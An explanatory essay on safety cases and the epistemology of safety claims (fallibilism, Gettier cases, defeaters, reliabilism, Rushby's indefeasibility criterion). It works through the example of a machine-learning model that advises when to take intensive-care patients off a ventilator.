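# Safety Cases and Fallible Knowledge of the Safety of AI Systems

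## What a safety case claims and what fallible knowledge means

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. A system is acceptably safe when its risk of harm is no greater than a limit agreed beforehand. Operators of nuclear plants, railways, oil platforms and military equipment write safety cases to show that they understand and control the dangers of what they run. Since 2024, some developers of advanced AI have also written them.

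The safety claim is the conclusion of a safety case, usually that the system is acceptably safe. People act on this claim when, for example, a regulator grants a licence or a hospital switches on a machine. It therefore matters whether a reader of a good safety case knows the claim is true or only believes it, and whether anyone could be certain of it. Philosophers have studied such questions since Plato in epistemology, the study of knowledge, and safety engineers have begun to borrow from their work.

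### Claim, argument and evidence

The UK Ministry of Defence's ASEMS procedure *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that makes "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for the safety of a system in "a given application in a given environment". The procedure allows this evidence to combine historical records, analyses, test results and expert judgement.

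The end of the definition limits the safety claim to an operating context, meaning a particular place, users, inputs and procedures. If the system moves to another place or other users, the original argument may no longer hold.

Evidence, such as a test report, supports a claim only through an argument. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, describes this argument as a hierarchy of steps. A top claim rests on subclaims, and each subclaim rests on evidence or on further subclaims. Every step needs a warrant, which is a stated reason why the material below it is enough to justify the claim above.

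According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), safety cases began in the British nuclear industry in 1965 and later spread to rail, oil and defence. They suit regulators who set goals and let operators show how they meet them, instead of imposing the same detailed rules on everyone. In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute made safety cases for AI a research agenda, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety frameworks. Feakins and colleagues object that much of this newer work focuses on a finished model at release. In the older industries, the case starts with the design and continues until the system leaves service.

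### A system that advises when to take a patient off a ventilator

About 40% of patients in intensive care need a mechanical ventilator, which moves air through a tube in the windpipe. Taking a patient off the ventilator is called "weaning", and removing the tube is called "extubation". The timing is hard to judge. Staying on the ventilator too long can cause airway injury, delirium, drug dependency or pneumonia, and increase the risk of death. A patient who comes off too early may be unable to breathe alone, and staff must then put the tube back, which happens to as many as a quarter of patients in some studies. Reinserting the tube causes severe discomfort and a longer stay in intensive care, and can also increase the risk of death.

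*Prediction of Weaning from Mechanical Ventilation using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Jia, Kaul and colleagues, 2021) presents a model to help with this decision. Every hour, the model uses 25 facts about the patient, including age, heart rate, level of sedation and ventilator settings, to predict whether the patient will be ready for extubation within the next hour. The researchers trained it on records from one hospital in Boston. On 231 admissions held back for the final test, its accuracy was 86%. When it predicted readiness, it was right 82% of the time, as judged by the hospital's records.

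An engineer would check ordinary software against a written specification. Nobody can write one here because clinicians have no agreed standard protocol for weaning, so the safety case has to support its conclusion in some other way. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) treats the missing specification as a general obstacle to applying established safety methods to machine learning.

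The top claim in a hospital's safety case for the model might be that, in its adult intensive care unit, with trained clinicians making the final decision, the system keeps the risks of early and late extubation within agreed limits. The claim needs a limit for each error because a model that never recommended extubation would avoid early extubations but leave every patient on the ventilator too long. A simplified argument for the claim could rest on three subclaims.

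| Subclaim | Evidence | Warrant |
|---|---|---|
| The model seldom judges readiness wrongly. | The test by Jia and colleagues on 231 admissions | The model did not train on these admissions, so it cannot have memorised the answers. |
| This hospital's patients and records resemble those the model learnt from. | A comparison of the two sets of records; a trial period in which the model runs but clinicians do not see its advice | A model's accuracy carries over only where its inputs are similar. |
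| Clinicians stop most wrong advice before it affects a patient. | Training records, simulated cases, observation on the ward | The clinician has the last word and can test the patient's breathing before removing the tube. |

Only the test in the first row exists. The hospital would have to gather the rest, though the researchers did produce explanations that bear on the third row and that a doctor can check for clinical sense. For one 78-year-old patient, the model scored staying on the ventilator at 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. The explanation listed changes that would lower the score to 0.17, including a completed breathing trial and a cut in supplied oxygen from 100% to 40%.

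The subclaims support the safety claim only in combination. If 18 of every 100 "ready" predictions are wrong, and clinicians reject nine in ten of those (an invented figure), fewer than two in 100 would lead to an extubation at the wrong time. That low rate depends mostly on the invented figure, which nobody could measure by testing the model alone.

### Justified true belief and the stopped clock

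Now suppose the hospital's safety team has read the finished case and accepts it. Does the team *know* that the system is acceptably safe?

On the traditional account, knowledge is justified true belief. The team knows the claim if it is true, they believe it, and they have adequate justification for believing it. A false belief is therefore not knowledge, however good the reasons for it, and neither is a lucky guess.

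In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier described cases that meet all the conditions and still do not seem to be knowledge. The easiest example to understand is older and comes from Bertrand Russell. In Rushby's telling, Alice looks at a clock that reads two o'clock and concludes that it is two o'clock. But the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true, and looking at a clock is normally a good reason for a belief about the time, but she is right only by luck. Her good luck in looking at that moment cancels out her bad luck in choosing a stopped clock.

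A safety case can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the hospital's team relies on an excellent test report that, because of a filing error, describes an earlier version of the model. The installed version happens to be acceptably safe as well. The team's belief that the installed version is acceptably safe is justified and true, but the report would have been the same if that version had been dangerous.

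Most proposed repairs tighten the condition on justification. Reliabilism, which Russell's student Frank Ramsey anticipated, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly yields true beliefs. Rushby replies that this only shifts the problem to what makes a process reliable, and prefers indefeasibility, which requires that no new information would overturn the belief. Either repair gives the hospital reason to check that the report describes the version on the ward.

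### Fallible and infallible knowledge

Infallibilists hold that a belief counts as knowledge only if its justification guarantees that it is true. On this view, a person does not know a claim if they could have had the same evidence while the claim was false. Fallibilists hold that a person can know something from evidence that leaves some possibility of error.

In the hospital example, suppose that the report is the right one this time and that the system does stay within its limits. An unsafe system could still have produced the same test results, by chance or because the testers overlooked some group of patients. An infallibilist concludes from this possibility that the team does not know the system is safe. A fallibilist accepts the possibility but can still say that the team knows, provided that its justification is good enough.

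The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallibilism* reports that most philosophers who work on knowledge are fallibilists. They reject the alternative because, if knowledge required a guarantee, people would know next to nothing about bridges, medicines or tomorrow's weather. But fallibilism also has a problem, because "We know the system is safe, but it might not be" sounds as if the speaker is taking back the first half of the sentence. Philosophers still argue over whether fallibilism is coherent.

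Fallible knowledge is always true, but its justification does not rule out every way of being wrong. If the ventilator system turns out to exceed its limits under the conditions the claim covered, the team never knew that it was acceptably safe; it had a justified belief that was false. Fallibilism also does not imply that what people call knowledge is probably false. Because the fallibility is in the justification, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy can apply the idea even to arithmetic. That 2 + 2 = 4 could not have been false, but a person may believe it on the word of an unreliable teacher, or through reasoning that sometimes leads to mistakes.

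Much confusion about safety comes from treating feeling certain, being unable to be wrong, and being right as the same thing. Feeling certain is a state of mind. A consultant who has watched the model give fifty good recommendations may feel no doubt, and the system may still exceed its limits. Being unable to be wrong means having evidence so strong that it could not exist if the claim were false. Neither the consultant's confidence nor any number of good recommendations establishes that. Being right depends only on the system and the ward, so a system can be acceptably safe even if a nervous regulator distrusts it.

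The ministry's definition can cause the same confusion, because "compelling" describes an effect on the reader. Rushby considers the word subjective and focuses on whether the case is valid. Rushby uses "confidence" to mean the strength of a belief, which an assessor may express as a probability. An assessor who gives a figure of 95% is stating how strongly they believe the claim and acknowledging that it could be false.

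### Defeaters

If justification can fall short, people who rely on it need a way to say where. The usual term is "defeater", meaning a consideration that, if accepted, would remove the justification for a claim. *Epistemic Defeaters*, which credits the standard definition to the philosopher John Pollock, gives the example of someone who has good reason to think that a bowl contains sugar until they stir a spoonful into a cup of coffee and the coffee tastes of salt.

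Defeaters differ in what they attack. Prakken's *An abstract framework for argumentation with structured arguments* distinguishes attacks on a conclusion, on an inference and on a premise, and calls the resulting defeats rebutting, undercutting and undermining, respectively. In a safety case, the targets are the claim, the step from evidence to claim, and the evidence. The ventilator system provides an example of each, two of them directly from the published study.

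A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. Suppose an audit at the hospital finds that staff had to reinsert the tube in far more of the patients weaned on the model's advice than the agreed limit allows. The audit is direct evidence against the top claim, whatever the earlier tests showed.

An undercutting defeater undermines the inference from the evidence to the claim without showing that the evidence is wrong. Jia and colleagues removed from their data 249 admissions in which the patient needed the tube again within 48 hours, along with the patients who died in hospital. They had a sound reason, since a failed extubation may have come too early and would have taught the model bad timing. But this left the test set with no patients for whom early extubation had gone wrong. The 86% may be correct, but it is weak evidence of how often the model would recommend extubation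 for such patients. The model may do well with them, but the test gives no reason to think so.

An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence itself. Hospital records have gaps, and the researchers filled a missing value with the patient's last earlier reading or, if there was none, with a later one. On a real ward, that later reading would not be available when the model made its prediction. Some of the test predictions may therefore have used later information, in which case the 86% figure overstates how well the model predicts from what is known at the time.

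Sources use these names differently. The textbook chapter *Truth, Knowledge, and Reasonable Belief* treats "undermining" and "undercutting" as the same thing, while the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* lists rebutting, undercutting and "no reason" defeaters. Engineers have reason to distinguish problems with the evidence from problems with the inference, because the remedies differ. The hospital could deal with the filled-in values by rerunning the same test on clean data, but it would need a different test to address the missing patients.

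A defeater can itself be defeated. If the alarming audit turns out to have counted patients whose tubes went back in for planned surgery, the original justification stands again. Accepting a safety claim therefore involves judging that the search for defeaters has gone far enough, and people have known weaknesses in making that judgement. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) names confirmation bias as one of them. A reviewer who expects the ventilator system to be safe may read past the 249 missing admissions.

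## The argument that a justified safety claim is fallible knowledge

Kaas and Habli (2024), in *Assuring AI safety*, argue that a hospital's safety team can know that its system is acceptably safe, although the team cannot be certain of it. Their main example is also an AI system that advises on extubation. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A safety claim describes a state of affairs, namely whether the system meets its safety requirements.
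2. A good safety case justifies people in believing the claim.
3. A justified true belief is knowledge if its justification comes from a reliable process.
4. Safety cases are informal arguments, and informal arguments cannot guarantee their conclusions.
5. So anyone who believes a true safety claim because of a good safety case knows it, but fallibly.

Kaas and Habli also argue that the nature of AI-enabled systems alone would rule out infallible knowledge of their safety. This conclusion is more convincing than some of the reasons they give for it.

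### Whether a safety claim only describes

Calling something safe often sounds like advice, since someone who says that lifts are safe usually means that people may ride in them. Kaas and Habli reply by separating the facts from the standard. An engineer can measure whether a lift's cables can bear a hundred times the heaviest load. Whether the figure should be a hundred or a thousand is a value judgement, but people made that judgement when they set the requirement. After that, "the lift is safe enough" means only that the cables meet that requirement.

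In the hospital, people have to weigh early extubations against late ones when they set the limits. Whether the system stays within those limits is then a question of fact.

Rudner (1953) argues in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that values enter again later, when someone accepts a hypothesis. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People would demand much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wonders what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists required, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

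Two hospitals can agree on the same limit for early extubations but differ in how sure the team must be that the system meets it. A hospital where nobody can quickly reinsert a tube at night could reasonably demand more evidence than one with an anaesthetist always on the ward.

The team could also fix the required level of confidence in advance, but Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, finds similar judgements throughout an investigation. "Inductive risk" is the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Researchers also take such risks when they choose methods, classify data and interpret results. In studies of whether the pollutant dioxin causes cancer in laboratory animals, a stricter test of statistical significance produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. Only a better experiment, such as one with more animals, can reduce both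 errors. In the ventilator study, Jia and colleagues faced choices of this kind when they decided which failed extubations to leave out and how to fill gaps in the records.

One reply is that assessors should only report how probable the claim is and leave others to decide whether to accept it. Rudner anticipated this and answered that reporting a probability of 95% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 95%, which calls for the same kind of judgement. Richard Jeffrey denied in 1956 that assigning a probability means accepting a hypothesis about it, and philosophers still disagree about who was right. The dispute matters less for safety cases than for pure science, because a safety case supports a decision to use a system, and somebody must eventually accept or reject the claim to make that decision.

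Kaas and Habli concede part of this in a footnote. They allow that values affect which evidence people gather and that two people may disagree about whether the same evidence is sufficient, but they maintain that the descriptive and evaluative sides of safety are separable in principle. They are right about the truth of the claim, since the rate of early extubations on the ward does not depend on how bad anyone thinks they are. Their position is less convincing about justification, because whether the team has enough evidence depends partly on how harmful a mistake would be.

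### Which process has to be reliable

Kaas and Habli adopt reliabilism to deal with Gettier's cases of beliefs that are true by luck. For the hospital's team, the relevant process might be reading and understanding the test results. But any process can be described in many ways, and whether it counts as reliable may depend on the description. Philosophers call this the generality problem.

Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, give the example of Smith, who looks out of a window and sees a maple tree. The process that formed her belief can be described as sight, which is fairly reliable, or as identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is usually unreliable because most solid obstructions are opaque. Reliabilists can't say whether Smith's belief is justified until they specify which description counts.

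The same difficulty affects the lucky beliefs that Kaas and Habli want to exclude. Someone who reads a stopped clock is also reading a clock, which is a reliable way to tell the time. Likewise, someone who trusts a report on the wrong version of a model is also trusting a professional test report, which is usually reliable. Reliabilism excludes these beliefs only if there is some reason to prefer the narrower descriptions, under which the methods are unreliable.

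Even when the hospital has the right report, its team could describe how it came to believe the safety claim in several ways.

| Description of the process | Record that could show whether it is reliable |
|---|---|
| This team's review of this safety case | None, because the review happens only once |
| Reviews by this hospital's safety team | A few earlier decisions, probably about other kinds of equipment |
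| Safety cases in all industries since 1965 | A long history, mostly of systems unlike this one |
| Safety cases for machine learning in intensive care | Very little so far |

Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It must follow a general principle instead of picking a description to suit each case, give plausible verdicts about which beliefs are justified, and not covertly rely on another theory of justification. The last condition rules out an answer safety engineers might give, that the relevant process is "following a good safety case". If "good" means "containing adequate evidence", the adequacy of the evidence fully explains why the belief is justified, and reliability adds nothing.

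Conee and Feldman looked for a solution in common sense, science and conversational context, and called the prospects "worse than bleak". According to PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, the verdict on several later attempts is still open. Some philosophers reply that every theory of justification faces a version of the problem. That may be a reason not to single out reliabilism, but it does not help the hospital decide which record to examine.

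To measure the reliability of any process, someone must also check independently how often its conclusions were true. Smith can go outside and look at the tree, but checking a safety claim about a rare harm may take years of use, and developers of advanced AI have written safety cases only since 2024. The premise about reliability is therefore best read as the conditional claim that if the process is in fact reliable, a true belief that comes from it is knowledge. Reliabilists can accept this, since they hold that a belief may be justified even when the believer cannot show that it is. But a regulator deciding whether to grant a licence needs someone to show that the belief is justified.

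### Knowledge cannot be false

Kaas and Habli call safety claims fallible knowledge claims because they can turn out to be false. This conflates fallible claims with fallible knowledge, which cannot be false. Kaas and Habli seem to accept the distinction elsewhere, since they describe knowledge as justified belief "assuming the truth" of the claim.

Because a claim must be true to count as knowledge, it can be hard to find out whether you know something. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a student who studied hard and feels confident while waiting for an exam result. From the definition of knowledge, the student can conclude only that if they passed, they know that they passed. The safety team is in the same position on the day before the hospital switches the system on. It can examine its evidence again, but it has no separate way to check that its safety claim is true.

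Some philosophers conclude that knowledge should not require truth. A draft book chapter, *Empiricism, Epistemology and the Gettier Problem* (2026), proposes that a claim counts as scientific knowledge if the evidence supports it well, even if it is false. It cites Mark Kaplan's point that once people are satisfied that a belief is well founded, they have nothing more to discover by asking whether they know it.

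This proposal to drop the truth requirement would suit regulators, who can inspect evidence but have no independent access to the truth. But it would let people say that the team had known the ventilator system was acceptably safe even if an inquiry found that it had exceeded its limits from the first day. Most philosophers find that unacceptable. Keeping the truth requirement also gives investigators a simple way to distinguish a hospital that knew its system was safe from one that had good evidence and was wrong.

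### What would make "acceptably safe" false

Rushby notes in *Logic and Epistemology* that engineers often state the top claim of a safety case as a quantity because the world is uncertain. Rushby's example is the claim that no catastrophic failure will happen during the lifetime of all aircraft of one type. Taken literally, that claim is false after a single catastrophe, but one catastrophe would not by itself disprove a claim that limits the probability of harm.

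Suppose the hospital's limit is one death from wrong advice per 10,000 recommendations, and the system makes 500 recommendations a year, each with the same risk. The claim is false if the actual risk exceeds that limit under the conditions the claim covers, even if nobody has died yet. With these invented figures, one year of use can establish little about whether the claim is true.

| Actual risk per recommendation | Chance of a year without a death | Chance of at least one death in a year |
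|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (at the limit) | 95% | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 (ten times the limit) | 61% | 39% |

A system ten times too dangerous would probably not kill anyone in its first year, and an acceptable system could cause a death in its first week. A death alone would therefore not show that the claim had been false. It would still be evidence against the claim, and the hospital should investigate, because a death is about eight times as likely in a year with the dangerous system as in a year with the acceptable one.

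Whether the claim is true also depends on how the hospital wrote the limit. Suppose that nine-tenths of the recommendations carry a risk of 0.5 deaths per 10,000, while the rest, all for patients with one lung disease, carry a risk of 4 per 10,000. The average is 0.85 deaths per 10,000 recommendations, which is within the limit, but the patients with the disease face four times the permitted risk. The system is acceptably safe if the limit applies to the average, but not if it applies to every group of patients.

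### Where the fallibility comes from

Kaas and Habli trace the fallibility of safety claims to informal argument. A formal argument uses symbols and fixed rules, so its conclusion must be true if its premises are true and nobody makes a mistake in applying the rules. Informal arguments use ordinary language, which is often ambiguous. Their example has the form "A, and B, or C", where A is that a battery is empty, B that a robot is standing still, and C that a patient is hungry. If the battery is full and the patient is hungry, the sentence is true on one reading and false on the other.

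Informal arguments also depend on their audience. A developer might tell a colleague that a model is safe to deploy because it scored 0.94 on a standard measure of accuracy. A clinician would also need to know what the measure means and why a high score bears on safety. Even then, as the philosopher Stephen Toulmin observed, the warrant linking the evidence to the conclusion usually allows for exceptions.

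Turning informal safety cases into formal proofs would not remove most of their fallibility. Rushby (2013), in *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases*, distinguishes "logic doubt", which is about whether a conclusion follows from its premises, from "epistemic doubt", which is about what people know of the system and its surroundings. Software can largely eliminate logic doubt, but epistemic doubt remains even when the logic is perfect. Rushby once used software to verify a version of the ontological argument, which aims to prove that God exists. The proof is formally correct, so readers who reject its conclusion have to look for a fault in the premises or in how the proof expresses its conclusion.

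An example in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) shows how doubt can move from the logic of a safety case to its premises. A developer may have robust incident monitoring, a procedure for revising its safety case, and emergency protocols, but these do not entail that it will take a model offline within seven days of detecting a new type of attack. The argument becomes valid if its author adds the premise that any developer with these three things will act within seven days. But anyone who doubted the original inference can doubt the new premise for the same reasons.

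A valid argument can also have a conclusion that is less probable than any of its premises. If an argument needs three premises and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 15%, so the argument guarantees only that its conclusion is at least 85% likely to be true. With ten such premises, that minimum falls to 50%. Rushby, in *Indefeasible Assurance*, accepts that deductive arguments from plausible premises yield only plausible conclusions, but still prefers them for safety cases.

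Some of the most important premises concern what the system ought to do, because a proof that software follows its requirements gives no protection if the requirements are wrong. Rushby's 2013 paper traces all software-related incidents in commercial aircraft to faulty requirements for the wider system, or to a mismatch between those and the requirements for the software. In one incident he describes, two engines stopped near the end of a flight from Hong Kong to London because certain fuel tanks were critically low. The aircraft had two fuel computers, each with a backup, and the one judged "healthiest" took control, but it could not send its output to the rest of the aircraft.

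Informality makes a safety case fallible, but a deeper cause is that the safety claim goes beyond the evidence. Kaas and Habli's example of a descriptive claim is the percentage of patients in a test set whom the system wrongly predicted to be ready for extubation. Anyone with the records can check that figure by counting. The safety claim also covers future patients, and evidence about past patients cannot guarantee that the system will be safe for them, however the argument is written.

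Formal proof does not make people infallible either. Kaas and Habli offer Gödel's incompleteness theorem as a conclusion that could not have been false, but they misdescribe it. Gödel showed that the formal systems he studied contain sentences that can be written in the system's language but not proved in it, whereas Kaas and Habli say he showed that some truths cannot be written in that language.

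### "We know it is safe, but it might not be"

The philosopher David Lewis thought that the oddity of such sentences counted against fallibilism. *Empiricism, Epistemology and the Gettier Problem* quotes a passage in which he asks contented fallibilists to listen again to "He knows, yet he has not eliminated all possible sources of error."

Lewis held that knowledge requires evidence that rules out every possibility of error except those people may properly ignore. Chen (2025) applies this idea to car safety in *Detangling Safety Knowledge with Contextualism*. The chapter objects that people learn about the world only through evidence that can mislead them, and that no rule about what to ignore can make such evidence infallible.

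One fallibilist explanation of the oddity, from Dougherty and Rysiew, is that the sentence can be true but misleading. People normally mention a possibility of error only when they take it seriously, so a hospital that adds "but it might not be" suggests that it has a particular reason for concern. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to G. E. Moore's example, "It's raining, but I don't believe that it is," which could be true but which nobody could sensibly assert.

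Stanley (2005), in *Fallibilism And Concessive Knowledge Attributions*, answers that the sentence is often false and that fallibilists never needed to defend it. On this view, "it might not be safe" means that what the team knows does not rule out danger. If the team knows that the system is safe, that knowledge does rule out danger. Fallibilists claim only that the team's *evidence* does not guarantee safety. *Epistemic Possibility, Concessive Knowledge Attributions, and Fallibilism* (2023) also treats such sentences as contradictory and accepts that people can know things on evidence that does not guarantee them. But it denies that people can know something that is not certain for them.

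Under both explanations, the hospital's team can know the claim is true without a guarantee. The team can avoid the puzzle by writing that its evidence supports the claim and listing what the evidence does not rule out, such as a higher risk for patients with a rare disease. The sentence "The system is acceptably safe, but it might harm a patient" raises no such puzzle, because an acceptably safe system can still carry some risk of harm. Both halves may be true, and a clinician may need to say both.

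### Whether statistics alone can give knowledge

Suppose someone holds one ticket in a fair million-ticket lottery. Before the draw, the ticket has a 99.9999% chance of losing, yet most people would deny that its owner *knows* it will lose. After the draw, they would say the owner knows it lost from reading the result in a newspaper, even if newspapers misprint results more than once in a million times. Knowledge therefore seems to require something other than a high probability.

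John Hawthorne's book *Knowledge and Lotteries* (2004) examines how widely the problem applies. People with lottery tickets say they know that they will not be able to afford an expensive holiday this year. If they will not be able to afford one, they will not win a large lottery prize. So either they know that they will not win such a prize, or they do not know that the holiday will be unaffordable.

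Safety claims can lead to the same problem. Suppose the hospital's system is exactly at its limit of one death in 10,000 recommendations. The next patient will almost certainly not die from wrong advice. If that high probability were enough for the team to know that the patient won't, the team could know the same about each of the next 10,000 patients. It could then conclude that none of them will die from wrong advice, even though the chance of at least one such death is 63%.

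This version of the problem does not apply to the top claim of the safety case, because that claim is about the level of risk rather than what will happen to any one patient. Similarly, people can know the odds in a lottery without knowing which ticket will win.

But the problem returns if the only evidence about the level of risk is statistical. Suppose the system has made 30,000 recommendations without causing a death. A system whose risk is just over the limit would do this about one time in 20. The hospital may have one of those systems, just as a ticket holder may have the winning ticket.

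The philosopher Martin Smith has proposed that evidence justifies a claim only if the claim's falsehood, given that evidence, would need an explanation. A newspaper printing the wrong lottery number needs an explanation, but an unlikely ticket winning does not, because one ticket had to win. An unacceptable system that gets through 30,000 recommendations without a death by chance needs no special explanation either. On Smith's view, the clean record therefore makes the safety claim probable but does not justify it.

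The hospital could add evidence about why deadly mistakes are rare. For example, clinicians might test each patient's breathing before removing the tube, and the test might detect nearly everyone who is not ready. If the risk were still above the limit, that would need an explanation, such as staff skipping the test or the test missing a particular group of patients. Smith's account therefore favours safety cases that explain how a system avoids harm over those that rely only on a success rate.

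David Papineau is more suspicious of the demand for knowledge. *Empiricism, Epistemology and the Gettier Problem* cites his argument that a concern with knowledge distorts the use of statistical evidence in criminal courts and causes similar harm elsewhere. For example, a hospital might have to choose between a system with an excellent record that nobody can explain and one with a convincing explanation but a worse record. If the records were long enough and came from similar patients, choosing the second system because its safety case came closer to knowledge would put patients at greater risk.

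## Rival accounts of what a safety case gives its reader

Others besides Papineau criticize the demand for knowledge. Rushby would set knowledge aside and ask only whether a belief is indefeasible. Chen keeps the word "know" but lets the standard for knowing vary with the speaker. Some philosophers and risk researchers would count a well-justified belief as knowledge even if it is false.

### Belief that no new information would overturn

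Rushby argues that only an omniscient being can tell which beliefs are true, so the best people can have is well-justified belief. He considers the justification adequate when the belief is indefeasible, meaning that no new information would make people give it up or, "more realistically", that nobody can imagine any information that would.

These are very different standards. If the hospital's ventilator system is too dangerous, that fact is information that would overturn the team's belief. A belief that no information at all would overturn must therefore be true, and the team cannot confirm that it holds such a belief without confirming that the belief is true. The realistic standard is achievable, but whether a safety case meets it depends on how well people can imagine what might go wrong.

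*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) bases a stricter method of writing safety cases on the realistic standard. Under this method, a case can be indefeasible even if doubts remain, provided that the people who wrote it have examined those doubts and consciously decided to accept them. Doubts that nobody has noticed still count against the case.

The definition itself has a problem, which philosophers illustrate with a library thief called Tom Grabit. Witnesses see Tom steal a book. They don't know that his mother says he was away and his identical twin was in the library. Her statement would undermine their belief if they heard it, but she has dementia and there is no twin. The definition must therefore disregard defeaters that other information defeats, which seems to start an endless regress. Rushby leaves this problem to philosophers, who put much of their effort into poorly justified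 beliefs that happen to be true, which are of no use to engineers.

To apply his criterion, Rushby separates evidence from reasoning. An evidential step goes from evidence, such as a test report, to a claim about the system. Such evidence rarely proves the claim, so people weigh it and accept the claim once the weight passes some threshold. A reasoning step goes from accepted subclaims to a broader claim. Rushby wants this step to be deductively valid, meaning that if the subclaims are true, the broader claim must be true.

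The simplified argument for the ventilator system fails this test. Its subclaims are that the model "seldom" errs and that clinicians stop "most" of its wrong advice, and both could be true even if the remaining errors exceed the hospital's limits. The team would have to put figures in the subclaims and add a premise that the system causes no harm in other ways, such as by showing one patient's advice on another patient's screen.

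Rushby also distinguishes weak evidence from fundamentally flawed evidence. "Graduated" defeat is a matter of degree. For example, the researchers tested their model on 231 admissions, and a test on 2,000 would have left less doubt. "Noetic" defeat means that something wrong or missing undermines the whole basis of the evidence, as when the tested version is not the installed one. Safety case writers can manage graduated defeat by collecting more evidence, but they have to eliminate noetic defeat. The ventilator study did not include patients who needed the tube again, which is a noetic defeater for a claim about those patients. Adding 2,000 more admissions chosen in the same way would not remove it.

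### How much a piece of evidence weighs

It is tempting to accept a claim whenever the evidence makes it highly probable. But the claim may have been highly probable already, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, point out, in which case the evidence may have contributed almost nothing. Good evidence also has to discriminate between the claim and its negation. Rushby recommends a measure that John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim published in 1952:

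(P(E|C) − P(E|not C)) / (P(E|C) + P(E|not C))

P(E|C) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(E|not C) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The result is near 1 for very strong evidence, near 0 for evidence that barely distinguishes a true claim from a false one, and negative for evidence against the claim.

Suppose the hospital could run either of two tests, and its team is 90% confident in the system before testing. All the figures are invented.

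| Test | Chance of passing if the system is safe | Chance of passing if it is unsafe | Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes patients who needed the tube again | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 96% |
| Leaves those patients out | 0.9 | 0.8 | about 0.06 | 91% |

The team could report confidence above 90% after either test. But only the test that includes the difficult patients does much to justify that confidence, because an unsafe system would usually fail that test.

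Evidence that sounds strong can have zero weight. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine engineers who need to show that their test oracle, the means of deciding whether the software passed each test, is sound. The engineers validated it extensively on the previous version of the software, but some requirements have since changed. For those requirements, the old results are equally likely whether or not the oracle is sound.

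An observation that fits a claim can count against it. In an example by the statistician I. J. Good, there are two possible worlds. One has 100 ravens, all black, and a million other birds. The other has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. Someone picks a bird at random and gets a black raven. That result is about ten times as likely in the world with the white raven, so it is evidence against the claim that all ravens are black. It scores about −0.8 on Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure.

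After a long run of passed tests, another pass is expected, so by the same mathematics it adds little. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore advise looking for a different sort of evidence. For the ventilator system, a trial period on the hospital's own ward would probably add more than another batch of records from Boston. Rushby concedes that people find it hard to put credible probabilities into such formulas. In practice, he expects people to settle most cases by skilled judgement and to use the calculations to train that judgement.

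### Whether the list of hazards is complete

Most writers on safety cases accept "inductive" reasoning steps, in which the subclaims strongly suggest the claim above them but don't guarantee it. Some think that complexity and uncertainty make anything stronger impossible. Rushby "emphatically" disagrees, because any gap between the subclaims and the claim leaves room for a defeater. For example, an aeroplane with safe wheels, rudder and wings is not necessarily safe. In other steps, the subclaims can be made to guarantee the claim. If three parts of a system take 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds, the system meets a limit of 10 milliseconds, provided that the links between them add no more than 1 millisecond in total.

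Hazards are harder because nobody has a definitive list of them. Suppose the hospital identifies seven, shows that it controls each one, and concludes that its system is acceptably safe. That conclusion does not follow, because there may be an eighth. Rushby would add the premise that the list is complete and support it with evidence about the search: which method the team used, how diligently they applied it, and how well it has worked before. The argument is then valid, and whether there is an eighth hazard becomes a question about evidence, which people can weigh.

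The obvious objection is that no team can know it has thought of everything. The philosopher Carl Hempel raised a similar problem for science. A metal bar lengthens in proportion to the rise in temperature unless something rigid encases it or someone is hammering one end flat, and the list of such exceptions is unlimited. Rushby accepts that people cannot be sure of having listed every such condition. He replies that an author who writes "these are all the hazards" has to defend the statement and shows reviewers exactly where to attack, whereas writing "there may be others" commits the author to nothing. A thorough record of answered objections also helps a team dismiss frivolous ones quickly.

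This is a good reason to write safety cases in Rushby's way, but it does not make a missed hazard any less likely. Evidence about how a team searched for hazards is only indirect evidence that it found them all. A diligent team using a respected method can still miss a danger that nobody in its field has seen, and the method's past success is relevant only if the new system resembles the old ones.

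Rushby admits that learned software weakens that resemblance. His approach depends on considering every contingency, so people must be able to know and list them all. Designers of conventional aircraft can make conservative choices that keep behaviour predictable, but a self-driving car has software whose internal structure is opaque, and it shares the road with drivers who do unexpected things. Rushby believes the approach can still work if engineers gather some of the evidence while the system is running, but he leaves this to future research.

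Bloomfield and Rushby add that a safety case can only set out reasons for safety that are already present in a system's design, and systems that use machine learning may lack the structure to provide any. For example, nobody designed the path from the ventilator model's 25 facts to its recommendation. They propose instead placing such a component where it needs little trust. In the hospital, most of the safety case would then rest on the clinician's test of the patient's breathing.

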